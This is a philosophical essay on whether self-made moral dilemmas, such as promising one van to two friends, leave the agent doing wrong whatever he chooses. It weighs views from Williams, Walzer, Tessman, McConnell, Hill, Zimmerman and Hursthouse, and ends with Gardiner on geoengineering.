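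It is also unclear how much the usefulness of guilt proves, because a feeling can be useful without being fitting. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* gives fear of a toy snake as an example of an unfitting feeling, though such fear might make a child more careful on country walks. Similarly, guilt about Saturday might make the owner more careful even if he did nothing wrong then. He may not need to feel guilty about Saturday anyway, because guilt about Wednesday could teach him the lesson he needs, which is not to promise the same van twice.

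### Williams's argument from regret

Williams had argued that moral conflicts are real fifteen years earlier, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), where he compared conflicts of duty with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Suppose I believe that a shop closes at five and also that I can buy milk there at half past five. When I find out which belief is false, I drop it without regret. But if I want to spend Saturday at the sea and also want to go to a friend's wedding, I can choose the wedding, be sure that I chose well, and still regret missing the sea.

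Williams thought that duties are more like desires in this respect. If choosing Ann showed that the van owner had never had a duty to Ben, he would have no neglected duty to regret. Yet people regret what they failed to do even when they are convinced they acted for the best. Williams complained that many moral theories cannot explain this regret because they eliminate the duty the person did not act on.

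Williams used the example of Agamemnon, who in Greek legend killed his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet could sail to Troy. He thought that someone in that position may be in agony because he is certain that neither course was better, rather than because he doubts that he chose the better one.

Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that another reason has defeated. This seems right. My wish to be at the sea may linger whether or not it makes sense, but Williams needs the regret to be appropriate. In the van case, one could point out that Ben was counting on the van, and Ann's better claim does not make him any less stranded. The owner can certainly regret that, but he could regret it just as much if he did nothing wrong on Saturday, so his regret does not show that he broke a duty that was still in force.

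Williams was also less hopeful than Marcus that moral conflicts could be prevented. He concluded that they are "neither systematically avoidable, nor all soluble without remainder". The van owner can take little comfort from that, because he could have avoided his conflict simply by telling Ben that the van was taken.

### Walzer's politician

The American political theorist Michael Walzer made a stronger claim, about guilt. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), he imagines a politician who has won office by promising to end a long colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital, set to go off within a day. The politician must decide whether to let his officers torture a captured rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. He believes torture is always wrong, but orders it to save the people in the buildings.

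Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give the order and still be guilty of a moral wrong. A politician who cared only about his own innocence would refuse, and one who cared only about politics would pretend he had nothing to feel guilty about.

Strictly speaking, this is not a dilemma, because one requirement overrides the other. Walzer argues that a person can still be guilty of breaking a duty that something more important overrode. Like Gowans, he thinks that every option in a conflict can involve wrongdoing, even when one of them is the right choice.

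Whether to agree with Walzer depends partly on what "wrong" means. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* uses the word for acts that are appropriate grounds for blame, condemnation or guilt, and observes that the less the word implies, the less it matters whether dilemmas exist. If Walzer means only that the politician did something terrible to a man who had a right not to suffer it, many people who think the politician was right to give the order will agree. If Walzer means that we should condemn the politician for giving the order, it is hard to see how we could also have advised him to give it.

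Another of Walzer's examples is closer to a self-made dilemma. A decent candidate needs votes that a dishonest local boss controls, and the boss wants contracts for building schools in return. Walzer asks whether the candidate should make the deal. Suppose that he does, and wins. He must then either hand out the contracts corruptly or break his word, and he faces that choice because he made the deal. If the deal was wrong but justified, as Walzer would allow, he can at least say that he had a serious reason for creating his dilemma, which the van owner cannot.

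Marcus wanted people in public life who would feel this sort of guilt. Such people would try to avoid dirty hands, but she also wanted them to be willing to take the moral risk of entering politics. This fits her later view that avoiding conflicts is not a strict duty, since a strict duty might keep the most conscientious people out of office.

### Requirements that nothing can make up for

Lisa Tessman gives a different reason for believing in dilemmas in *Moral Failure* (2015). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she calls a moral requirement negotiable if some other good can compensate for our failure to meet it, and non-negotiable if violating it causes a loss that no one should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. When two non-negotiable requirements conflict, as Sophie's do, the person facing them fails morally whatever she does.

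The requirement to lend someone a van is negotiable. If the owner pays for Ben to hire another one, Ben may have only the nuisance and the deceit left to complain about. But people can also bring about conflicts between non-negotiable requirements. Suppose a father takes his two small children out in a boat, knowing that he has only one life jacket. The boat sinks, and although he has to protect both children, he can save only the one he gives the jacket to. What each child stands to lose does not depend on how they got there, so Tessman's distinction seems to imply that the father commits a moral failure whichever child he saves, in addition to the wrong he did by setting out.

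Donagan would deny that strict requirements have to conflict in this way, because he thought all moral rules, not only the rule about promises, contain unstated conditions. A mother's duty might be to protect each of her children as far as she can without abandoning another, and Sophie could fulfil that duty. This reply less clearly helps the father, because Donagan let the conditions on promises excuse only people who had acted in good faith.

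One might also doubt that the terrible loss shows that the person who chooses has failed. Sophie's child should not have had to die, but it is natural to blame the guard, not Sophie. Nobody forced the father into the boat, so he is responsible for the death of the child he could not save. But that may be because he set out with only one jacket, rather than because of whom he gave it to.

### The four premises of the argument from residue

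Marcus, Williams and Tessman all argue from what people feel after a hard choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that McConnell finds four premises in this argument: the person feels remorse or guilt when she acts, the feeling is appropriate, she would also have felt remorse or guilt if she had acted on the other requirement, and that feeling would have been equally appropriate. The argument also assumes that these feelings are appropriate only in someone who has done wrong. If all this is true, she does wrong whichever requirement she acts on.

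The first and third premises are about psychology. They are probably true of Sophie, but little depends on them, because the argument could instead use the guilt a person ought to feel. The second and fourth are more important. McConnell objects to these, saying that supporters of dilemmas assume guilt is fitting when perhaps only regret is.

A supporter can reply that we would think there was something wrong with Sophie if she felt no guilt. We would, but we would think the same of people who have done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill, who, like Williams's lorry driver, kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be chilling if he told people that the death was terrible but not his fault, and that he owed the child's parents no apology. Since our discomfort would not prove that Bill had done wrong, discomfort at Sophie's lack of guilt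 would not prove that she had.

If guilt is fitting only for wrongdoers, supporters of the argument have to show that Sophie did wrong before they can say that her guilt is fitting. If guilt can be fitting without wrongdoing, Sophie's guilt does not show that she did wrong.

Several philosophers have argued for a looser link between guilt and wrongdoing. Greenspan (1992), in *Subjective Guilt and Responsibility*, argues that guilt feelings can make sense in people who do not believe that they are guilty, such as drivers in unavoidable accidents and people who survive when others die. Foot (2002), in *Moral Dilemmas Revisited*, similarly argues against both Marcus and Williams that feeling guilty after a serious dilemma does not imply that one is guilty. Many people, for example, feel guilty about staying home from work when they are really ill.

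*How Should One Feel?* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, goes further. It rejects the usual reasons for thinking that guilt, remorse and regret are appropriate after a dilemma, and argues that a truly admirable person would not feel them. This is hard to believe about Sophie. Williams had remarked that an admirable moral agent cannot be very different from a decent human being, and decent human beings do have these feelings. Greenspan (1994), in *Guilt and Virtue*, suggests that even perfect virtue would seem to require guilt in response to a dilemma, because a person's character is distinct from her record of action. If so, Sophie's guilt reflects well on her character, whatever it shows about what she did.

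### What Wednesday already explains

All four premises may be true of the van owner. But McConnell's note about conflicting promises suggests that he has reason to feel guilty about what he did on Wednesday, whichever friend he lets down.

A supporter of dilemmas might say that what the owner did on Wednesday cannot fully explain his guilt, because it is the same whichever friend he disappoints, while the guilt differs. If he lends the van to Ann, he will feel guilty towards Ben, and if he lends it to Ben, he will feel guilty towards Ann.

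But a man who drives home drunk does the same wrong whoever is on the road. If he hits a cyclist, he will feel guilty towards that cyclist in particular, and we don't need a second wrong to explain why. Similarly, the van owner put both of his friends at risk on Wednesday, and his choice on Saturday determined which of them would suffer for it.

Many people will also think the owner should feel worse than the equally careless man whose second friend phoned on Friday to say she no longer needed the van. But this extra guilt might be for the harm that Wednesday's promise led to, not for a second wrong.

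We need a case where only Saturday's choice could explain the guilt, so the person must face that choice without having done anything wrong beforehand, like the man who had one of his two vans stolen. It is much less obvious that he should feel guilty. Most people would probably expect him to be sorry, explain what happened and help his friend find another van. Sophie's case is therefore a better starting point than the double-promiser's for proving that dilemmas exist, although the double-promiser may still have done wrong on Saturday for some other reason.

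### Greenspan's reply to Marcus

In *Moral Dilemmas and Guilt*, Greenspan (1983) discusses Marcus's claim that a doctor whose two patients need him equally ought to save each of them, though he cannot save both. She agrees with Marcus that the doctor's problem is more than uncertainty about which patient to save. But according to the abstract on PhilArchive, she thinks guilt is inappropriate when obligations merely conflict. The person has an overriding obligation to choose, and after choosing does nothing wrong by ignoring the other obligation. Sophie's situation is worse, because all her options are seriously wrong and she cannot permissibly choose any of them.

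The van owner looks more like the doctor than like Sophie. He would clearly do wrong if he left the van in the drive all day to avoid favouring anyone, which suggests that he too has an overriding obligation to choose. On Greenspan's view, he could then lend it to Ann without doing wrong by refusing Ben.

But the van owner gave Ben his word, while the doctor has not promised his patients anything. The doctor owes each of them help because they need it and he can give it, and the patient he does not treat can see that somebody else needed him just as much. Owens thinks breaking a promise can wrong the person who received it even when breaking it is right. If he is correct, Greenspan's reply does not fully clear the owner.

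Greenspan's view fits the father in the boat better. He made neither child a promise to save that one first, and he owes them both help much as the doctor owes it to his patients. Unlike Sophie, he doesn't have to pick one of them for a guard to kill. Greenspan's distinction therefore suggests that he does nothing wrong when he puts the jacket on one child, while Tessman's suggests that he fails the other. Greenspan's answer seems more plausible, because it is hard to name anything he ought to do differently once the boat is sinking. He may rightly feel guilty for the rest of his life, but he should feel guilty about taking two children out with one life jacket, not about the choice he made in the boat.

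## The view that a right act is always left, however one got here

Greenspan would clear the father in the boat but not Sophie, because she thinks all of Sophie's options are seriously wrong. Thomas Hill, Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman would clear Sophie too. They hold that nobody is ever in a position where every option is wrong, and Hill defends this even for people who are solely to blame for their situation. On Hill's view, the van owner did wrong on Wednesday but can still act rightly on Saturday. McConnell supplied several of this side's arguments, although he aimed them only at dilemmas that are not the agent's fault.

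### From two duties to one impossible duty

The best-known argument against dilemmas uses two principles. One is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. The other, called agglomeration, is that a person who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both. McConnell states the argument in symbols. In the van case, let O(A) mean that the owner ought to lend it to Ann, and O(B) that he ought to lend it to Ben.

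1. O(A).
2. O(B).
3. He cannot do both.
4. By agglomeration, O(A and B): he ought to lend it to both of them.
5. But "ought" implies "can", and he cannot do both, so O(A and B) is false.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Since nobody can do much about line 3, we have to give up one of the two duties or one of the two principles.

Defenders of dilemmas give up a principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected "ought" implies "can", while Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected agglomeration. Defenders need an independent reason to think the principle false, because if their only reason is that dilemmas exist, they and their opponents are at a standoff.

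Agglomeration seems natural enough. If I ought to water the plants and ought to feed the cat, I ought to do both, and McConnell points out that necessity works the same way. One might doubt the principle when the duties are to different people. Ann and Ben each have a claim to the van, but neither has a claim that the owner lend it to both. That is a fair point about obligations in Owens's sense, which a person can have even when he ought not to fulfil them. It is less persuasive about what the owner ought to do all things considered, because that question concerns his Saturday as a whole.

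The principle that "ought" implies "can" is harder to defend in self-made cases. Suppose the owner escapes his dilemma on Friday night by driving the van into a lake. He can't lend it to anyone on Saturday, so the principle implies that he no longer has a duty to, which seems too convenient. A supporter of the principle can answer that the owner broke faith with both friends on Friday, when he made it impossible to keep his word, and that he now has other duties, such as telling them in time to make new plans. This answer seems to capture what is wrong with sinking the van, and it doesn't imply that he must still lend it.

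Another argument relies on neither principle. Lending the van to Ben means not lending it to Ann, so if the owner ought to lend it to Ben, it seems that he ought not to lend it to Ann. But he also ought to lend it to Ann, so lending it to her would be both a duty and forbidden. Anyone who accepts this must deny either that people may do what they have a duty to do or that what they may do is never forbidden. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* quotes Conee, who finds the idea that two such duties conflict "absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible". Even Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought that a logic of obligation that allowed such clashes would be left with only truisms and paradoxes.

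Defenders of dilemmas more often reject an earlier step in this argument, denying that a duty to do one thing always brings a duty to do whatever that involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges this argument harder to escape than the one from agglomeration, though philosophers have discussed it less.

### Whether it is unfair to demand the impossible

*A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* treats all these principles as plausible but doubts that they can settle the matter, because people who believe in dilemmas can reject some of them without contradicting themselves. It argues against dilemmas on moral grounds instead.

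If a god arranged the world so that people could not keep all his commandments, then condemned them for breaking some, they would have a legitimate complaint against him. Anyone who tells Sophie that she did wrong whichever child she named seems open to the same complaint, since he treats a victim as a wrongdoer. Any moral theory that allows dilemmas can be revised by replacing any two duties that a person cannot both fulfil with a single duty to do one or the other. The revised theory is fairer, and if unfairness is a fault by the original theory's standards, the revised theory is better even by those standards.

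One objection is that a fairer morality may not be the true one. An unfair tax law, after all, is still the law. The reply is that morality differs from law because we discover moral principles partly by asking which principles deserve our allegiance. This is plausible, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that life is simply unfair.

The argument is much less convincing in the van case. The owner can hardly complain that it is unfair to expect him to keep two promises when nobody forced him to make the second. A man who borrows from two banks, knowing he can repay only one, gets little sympathy if he objects that both expect repayment. So one could accept the argument about Sophie and still agree with Donagan about the van owner.

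### What a wrongdoer needs to know

McConnell's own argument starts from the fact that people who seem to be in a dilemma ask for advice. Suppose the owner asks his sister what to do. If she thinks he is in a real dilemma, she can apparently tell him only that he ought to lend the van to Ann and ought to lend it to Ben, which he already knew. People also worry afterwards about whether they chose rightly, which would be pointless if they knew that either choice was wrong.

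Believers in dilemmas can answer that nobody knows in advance whether a conflict is a real dilemma, so it makes sense to ask which act is right. McConnell replies that they must then treat every conflict as if it had a right answer, and can no longer identify any particular case as a real dilemma. If they say instead that a person should stop asking once she has thought hard enough, they must call much ordinary doubt irrational, including the doubt that Sartre's student would probably have felt for years.

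But the sister could be more helpful than McConnell allows. She could say that the owner will do wrong either way, but less wrong by letting Ben down, because Ann needs the van more. Gregory gave the same kind of advice about the lowest wall. So someone who believes in self-made dilemmas can still guide a wrongdoer.

Hill wants more than guidance about the lesser wrong. He accepts that people are often guilty, but he thinks morality calls on each of them "to decide conscientiously and to act rightly from that point on" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A moral theory with instructions only for people who have never done wrong would apply to hardly anyone.

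Hill and Donagan can give the owner the same advice, but they disagree about whether following it is right or merely the least wrong option. Suppose his sister tells him to lend the van to Ann, then blames him for letting Ben down when he does. He could fairly ask what she wanted him to do instead. If she answers that he should have thought of that on Wednesday, she is blaming him for what he did on Wednesday, and Hill can agree with her. If she means that he should have done something else on Saturday, she has to say what. This argument works as well for the owner as for Sophie, because he has to choose on Saturday no matter who caused the problem.

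Gowans would defend the sister. He grants that deliberation can't coherently end in a decision to do two incompatible things, so he agrees that the owner must settle on one. The sister might mean only that Ben has a complaint about what happened on Saturday, not that the owner should have chosen differently. That is coherent, but calling the act "wrong" would then mean only that Ben can complain of it, and would no longer imply that the owner should have avoided it.

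Hill allows for "gaps" in a moral theory, cases that it cannot resolve even in principle. In such a case, the owner may have no moral reason to prefer Ann to Ben, but it doesn't follow that he does wrong whichever he picks.

### What to do once one has broken a duty

An obligation that says what to do after breaking another obligation is a contrary-to-duty obligation. If you have crashed a borrowed car, for instance, you ought to tell its owner. Such duties are familiar, but they are surprisingly hard to write down in deontic logic. In *Contrary-to-duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed why with four statements about a man whose neighbours need help:

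- He ought to go and help them.
- It ought to be the case that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

All four statements could easily be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. But if he ought to go, and ought to tell them if he goes, then standard deontic logic implies that he ought to tell them. It also implies that he ought not to tell them, since he isn't going. Rewriting one of the conditional statements can remove the contradiction, but the rewritten statement then follows trivially from one of the others, so the four are no longer independent.

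Hardly anyone would think the man trapped in a dilemma, although it seems that he both ought and ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. He should go, and if he doesn't, he should at least not mislead them. The contradiction comes from confusing what he should do if he goes with what he should do if he stays at home. One common solution ties each duty to a set of circumstances. Telling them is part of the best course open to him, but if he stays at home, the best course includes keeping quiet.

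One can arrange the van owner's duties in the same way. He ought to keep both promises, which is why he should never have made the second. If he cannot keep both, he ought to keep the weightier one. If they are equally weighty, he ought to keep one or the other. Anyone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" will say that the duty to keep both has lapsed by Saturday, but he still has a duty he can fulfil.

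The comparison is inexact, because Chisholm's man could still put on his coat and go. Philosophers disagree about how to treat failings that a person could avoid but won't, as in the case of Professor Procrastinate. The owner's case is simpler, because nothing he does now can change what he promised on Wednesday.

When the promises are equally weighty, the owner has one duty he can fulfil instead of two that he can't both fulfil. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, argues that in insoluble conflicts generally, the only obligation is to satisfy one claim or the other. We already think this way about charity. If someone can afford a worthwhile gift to only one of several good charities, few people will say that he fails morally by leaving out the rest. But he hadn't promised the others anything, and a believer in dilemmas will say that this is the crucial difference.

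Some people may also find it repugnant to say that Sophie only has to save one child or the other, because this suggests that she might as well toss a coin. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* answers that a person can have a duty to do one of two things even if some ways of choosing between them are unacceptable. Tossing a coin over a child's life might suggest that Sophie did not appreciate what was at stake. In the van case, a coin toss might be the best method, since neither friend could then accuse the owner of favouritism.

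### Wrong compared with what

Zimmerman's account of duty helps explain why some option should always be right. *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (Zimmerman 2007) starts from Ross's idea that a right act is one that suits the agent's situation. An act is wrong overall if some alternative suits the whole situation better, or less badly, and right if none does. Every option could be wrong only if each had a better alternative, which is impossible with only a few options unless the comparisons go round in a circle. If lending the van to Ann and lending it to Ben suit the situation equally well, and nothing suits it better, both are right.

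Zimmerman ultimately prefers a version of this account that judges an act by its prospects of success rather than its actual results, but that version still compares the options. He also distinguishes overall obligations from prima facie ones, which concern only one aspect of a situation. The owner could then have a prima facie obligation to each friend without having two overall obligations.

Past wrongdoing is part of the situation. Zimmerman suggests that if you have insulted a man called Bert for no reason, it might be best to apologise in person. A short message on his answering machine would be less suitable, and buying him a new car would be absurd. If you cannot both make amends to Bert and keep a promise to somebody else, which you should do depends on the details. Similarly, the van owner's situation on Saturday includes his having misled Ben, so he does not act rightly if he hands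 Ann the keys and switches off his phone.

All this depends on treating "wrong" as a comparison. Someone who thinks betrayal is wrong whatever the alternatives will say that the best available act can still be wrong. Conee argued from a similar assumption, that an act's moral status depends partly on the status of its alternatives. Peter Vallentyne replied that this assumption is too controversial to be used to prove that dilemmas are impossible. He thinks logic may rule out cases in which a person has two incompatible duties, but not cases in which everything she could do is forbidden. This matters more for Sophie than for the van owner, whose options are innocent apart from his promises.

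### Guilt about Wednesday, regret about Saturday

This side can explain why the owner feels bad without holding that he did wrong on Saturday. He feels guilty about the double promise and regrets that one of his friends had to go without the van. It makes sense for him to tell Ben, "I'm sorry I promised you the van when I'd already promised it to Ann," but not "I should have lent it to you instead," unless he thinks he chose badly.

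Hill thinks that people in tragic cases should feel more than mild regret. Guilt about the choice itself would be inappropriate, but they should feel especially bad about those they harmed and regret their own part in the harm.

The owner may well feel something closer to guilt about Saturday too, but the case of Bill, McConnell's blameless driver, suggests that this would prove little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill's feeling after the child's death is best described as remorse or guilt. A friend might suggest therapy, yet most of us would understand him. People who have caused great harm naturally wonder whether they were at fault, and they can't adjust their guilt to match their exact share of responsibility.

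An important difference between the two is that Bill never chose to hit the child, whereas the owner chooses to refuse Ben. But if people can feel guilty for harm that was not their fault, the owner's guilt about Saturday is not enough to show that he did wrong then. Adam Smith used the word "piacular" for people such as Oedipus who commit an offence in ignorance and have something to atone for, although they are not guilty.

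In his University of Waikato doctoral thesis, *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, Lane (2025) looks for a better explanation of these feelings. He assumes that in a choice between two acts, a person always ought to do one, the other, or either. He then asks whether a right act can also be wrong. It seems obvious that it cannot, but it also seems appropriate for people to be distressed about acts that were right. In one of his examples, from the television series *The West Wing*, the president orders the assassination of a foreign official who has supported terrorism. The episode encourages viewers to think the order is justified, yet its final scene shows the president in darkness.

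Gowans and Tessman would say that such a person is distressed because he has done wrong. Lane rejects their accounts and draws on what the American philosopher Susan Wolf called a nameless virtue, which is roughly a readiness to take responsibility for the consequences of what one does, even when they are not one's fault. Wolf introduced it to deal with luck in how our actions turn out, and Lane argues that it also explains distress after a right but terrible choice. On this account, the president can be distressed because he takes responsibility for a killing, not because he should have refused to order it.

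This is a better reply to Walzer and Gowans than to Marcus. Lane assumes, relying on other philosophers' arguments, that Sophie ought to save one child or the other, and Marcus denied that this was all she ought to do. Lane's explanation also seems less necessary for the van owner, who has something to feel guilty about anyway. But it may explain why the owner should care about Ben's spoilt Saturday as well as his own conduct on Wednesday. If he said, "My mistake was on Wednesday, and I've apologised for it," while Ben sat at home with nothing to drive, he would be right about when he made his mistake but would lack the virtue Wolf described.

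### Whether the owner gets off lightly

Lemmon complained that a view of this kind makes the moral life too easy. McConnell answered that it can still be very hard, because people often have to act before they know what is right. Zimmerman (1996), in *Dilemmas*, likewise says that nobody denies that life can present us with excruciating choices. These replies are about how hard it is to choose, but the complaint about the van owner is that he seems to have reduced his duties by promising too much. He promised the van to two people, and now he has a duty to lend it to only one of them.

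The reply is that acting rightly now does not cancel what the owner already owed. A tenant who missed last month's rent and pays this month's on time has done the right thing this month, but he is still a month behind. McConnell remarks in a note that we do not simply let bygones be bygones, since we recognise duties to make amends. The owner wronged both friends on Wednesday by promising Ben something he was not free to give and by putting Ann's Saturday at risk.

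Suppose the owner had promised the van to five friends. On Saturday he rightly lends it to one, and four go without. He should not have made four of those promises, so he has committed one wrong for each person he lets down. Donagan would count the four broken promises as well. It is not obvious what counting them separately adds, since the four friends have much the same complaint either way, that he said they could have the van and they can't.

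This view also avoids Dunn's problem about the two equally careless men. Neither has to do a second wrong on Saturday, so the one whose friend never phoned has more to put right but is not guilty of any further wrong.

Ben may still object that the owner broke a promise to him on Saturday, and that this is more than a delayed effect of what the owner did on Wednesday. Owens would agree, and Hill and Zimmerman could accept the point by saying that the owner wrongs Ben without acting wrongly overall. They would keep their claim that a right act is always left, but concede to Gowans that doing it may still leave someone with a grievance about Saturday.

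## Virtue ethics: the best act left may earn no credit

Hill and Zimmerman can say that the van owner acts rightly on Saturday but must still answer for what he did on Wednesday. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading defender of virtue ethics, the approach to morality that begins with good character, would be less willing to say that he acts rightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) illustrates the approach with the example of helping someone in need. A utilitarian will point to the good that helping does, a deontologist to a moral rule, and a virtue ethicist to the fact that helping would be charitable or benevolent.

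In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Hursthouse holds that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. A virtuous person has and exercises the virtues, which are the character traits that human beings need to live well. Virtuous people need not all do the same thing. In a footnote to *Virtue Theory and Abortion* (1991), Hursthouse imagines one woman who takes her father off life support and another who keeps hers on it, and allows that both may be right.

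The definition is hard to apply to self-made dilemmas. A virtuous person would not have promised one van to two friends, so it is unclear what she would characteristically do when Saturday comes. If there is nothing she would do, it seems nothing the owner can do is right. In the same footnote, Hursthouse writes that she means to allow for circumstances in which no action is right, namely "those into which no virtuous agent could have got herself".

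### The man who promised marriage to two women

In one of Hursthouse's examples, a man has got two women pregnant after promising to marry each of them. He can marry only one. Suppose the first, Clara, has no money and her parents have thrown her out, while the second, Dora, has a good income and a family who will help with the baby. If both still want to marry him, he should probably marry Clara.

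Hursthouse can reach this answer by applying the virtues and vices directly. Each virtue provides an instruction, such as to act honestly, and each vice a prohibition, such as not to be cruel. The man can therefore ask whether it would be callous to leave Clara with nothing, and whether it would be cowardly to leave town. Asking what a virtuous man would do in his place would not help, because a virtuous man would not be in that situation. Hursthouse never thought that people had to decide that way, and in her 1991 article she mocks the idea that a pregnant fifteen-year-old must ask herself whether Socrates would have an abortion in her circumstances.

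If he marries Clara, he has made the right decision, but Hursthouse distinguishes a right decision from a right act. Van Zyl quotes her in *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?* as defining a right act as one that merits praise and that the agent can take pride in. The man can hardly take pride in marrying Clara, because he breaks his word to Dora and leaves her to have the baby alone. Hursthouse can therefore advise him to marry Clara and still withhold what she calls a "tick of approval".

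An act can be the best one left and still earn no credit. If a pupil has left an essay until the last night, a teacher may rightly advise handing in two good pages instead of six bad ones, but that doesn't commit her to giving the two pages a good mark.

It is less clear why the man should get no approval. Hursthouse mostly applies her distinction to tragic dilemmas, in which a good person has to choose between terrible acts through no fault of her own. Her definition makes an exception for them. A decision in a tragic dilemma is right if a virtuous person would make it, but the act may be "too terrible" to call right. The person who does it is not to blame and acts with great pain, but the act mars her life.

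This exception doesn't fit the man with two fiancées. Marrying Clara is not a terrible thing to do, and he is to blame for having to choose. If he gets no approval, that must be because of how he came to face the choice and what his choice does to Dora. He also can't use the exception to decide, since it again depends on what a virtuous person would decide. He has to look for advice in the rules about honesty, cruelty and so on.

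Van Zyl thinks Hursthouse should approve of what a virtuous person would do even in tragic dilemmas. Her example is Walzer's politician, who orders torture to find hidden bombs. If a virtuous person would give that order in his circumstances, then by Hursthouse's own definition the politician acts well, however much he suffers for it later. Hursthouse says he is blameless, so it is hard to explain in what sense his act is "terrible", and withholding approval seems to count his bad luck against him. These are good objections, but they concern people who are not at fault, and the man with two fiancées cannot blame his situation on luck.

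Hill, who thinks we can always act rightly from now on, might say that the man does the right act but deserves no praise for it. We often separate the two, as when a shopkeeper does the right thing by giving the correct change, but only because an inspector is watching. If so, Hill and Hursthouse disagree mainly about the word "right", since both can tell the man to marry Clara and both can blame him for his promises. Still, Hursthouse's distinction has the practical advantage of explaining why the man shouldn't congratulate himself on doing the decent thing, as he may be tempted to do.

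### How much of the past belongs to the circumstances

A defender of Hursthouse's definition could describe the circumstances more narrowly. Like the double-promiser, the man who lost one of his two vans to a thief has one van and two promises to keep, but he may be perfectly virtuous. If he would lend the van to Ann and help Ben find another, then it is right for the double-promiser to do the same.

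This works for the choice between Ann and Ben, but the double-promiser also has to admit to Ben what he did on Wednesday, and a virtuous person would not have done it. If we include Wednesday's promise in the circumstances, we can explain why he should admit it, but then no virtuous person could be in those circumstances.

### Johnson's objection and the replies

The philosopher Robert Johnson turned this difficulty into a general objection in *Virtue and right* (2003). As Nieswandt and Hlobil explain in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, if there is a right act in any circumstances that only a person with some fault could be in, Hursthouse's definition is false, because a fully virtuous person could never be there to do it.

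Johnson gives the example of a habitual liar who is trying to reform. Suppose he writes down every lie he tells and reads the list on Sundays. An honest person would have no lies to list, so the definition seems to imply that the liar does not act rightly in keeping his list. Johnson also discusses people who avoid temptation. A man who has just given up gambling may need to take the long way home to avoid the casino. A fully virtuous person could walk past it, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such people as doing what they should without having to struggle against contrary desires.

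Hursthouse could say that these people make the right decision but earn no approval. That is plausible for the man who had to let down Dora or Clara, but much less so for the liar, whose list harms nobody and who surely deserves some credit for keeping it. So besides finding a gap in a definition, the objection suggests that people can still earn credit for how they deal with a fault they have or a predicament they created.

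Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, proposes to define right action by a virtuous person's reasons instead of by what she does. An honest person cares about not deceiving people, and that is a good reason for a liar to keep his list, even though she doesn't need one. This reply also suits the van owner, who has to tell Ben something no virtuous person would have to say. He can say it for a reason she would recognise, which is that Ben is relying on him and ought to know the truth.

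McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, offers several other answers. One drops the virtuous person from the test and counts an act as wrong if and only if a vicious person would do it. The liar's list then causes no difficulty. But vicious people also do many innocent things. A vicious person might lend Ann the van because he hopes to borrow money from her. The proposal therefore needs some way to pick out the acts that show his vice.

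In another of McAleer's solutions, the virtuous person remains the standard and self-improvement is "countererogatory", meaning wrong but still good to do. This is consistent, but a liar told that keeping his list is wrong might reasonably stop. McAleer also suggests a standard from the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who valued a kind of righteousness that McAleer understands as doing what is appropriate to the situation. This standard is close to Zimmerman's account and handles self-made dilemmas well, because what is appropriate can depend on what one has already done.

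One could also treat the virtuous person as an adviser. She would tell the liar to keep his list and the owner to phone Ben, and we might say that their acts are right because she would recommend them. But she must have reasons for this advice. Plausibly, those reasons make the acts right, and she is just good at noticing them.

Johnson's objection seems to succeed against the definition as Hursthouse first states it. Some replies repair the definition, but the more they say about reasons and situations, the less it relies on the virtuous person. Hursthouse can still distinguish a good decision from a creditable act, but when she withholds credit she needs to say what is wrong with the act, as she can when the man abandons Dora.

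### Gardiner on geoengineering

Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, applies Hursthouse's idea of a marred life to a choice that whole societies might face. Geoengineering is the deliberate manipulation of the environment on a global scale. In 2006 the climate scientist Paul Crutzen suggested research into one form of it, injecting sulphate particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. He thought cutting emissions would be far better but saw little reason to expect it. Global carbon emissions had risen by almost thirty per cent between 1990 and 2005.

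Gardiner calls the resulting case for research the "Arm the Future" argument. If emissions are not cut, people may eventually have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, so they should choose it. They will have that option only if scientists start serious research soon, so scientists should start.

The argument leaves unclear who "we" are. The generation that fails to cut emissions will probably not be the one that has to choose, since most writers expect the crisis in the second half of this century at the earliest. For the people who do have to choose, the dilemma would be more like Sophie's than the van owner's. It is self-made only if we think of humanity, or a country, as one agent over time.

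Gardiner accordingly suggests that those who choose geoengineering may incur what he calls a marring evil. This is a negative evaluation of an act that arises when someone justifiably chooses the lesser evil in a tragic situation, and that counts seriously against her life as a whole. Geoengineering might do less harm than a catastrophe but harm different people, and it could be hard to live with having harmed them. He suggests that those whose inaction brought about the crisis may have their lives blighted rather than merely marred, particularly if, for modest benefits to themselves, they left others to make such a choice.

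If the crisis came sooner, the same people might be in both groups. They would then be in the van owner's position, though with far more at stake. They would have to answer for having made geoengineering necessary, and perhaps also live with having carried it out.

### A reason against the act, or a judgement on the agent

None of this shows that they should refuse to geoengineer. By definition, a marring evil comes from a justified choice, so we cannot prove that someone ought not to do an act by showing that it would mar her life. Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, replies to Gardiner that if we really were forced to choose, we ought to geoengineer. Gardiner could accept this and still say that the choice would mar us.

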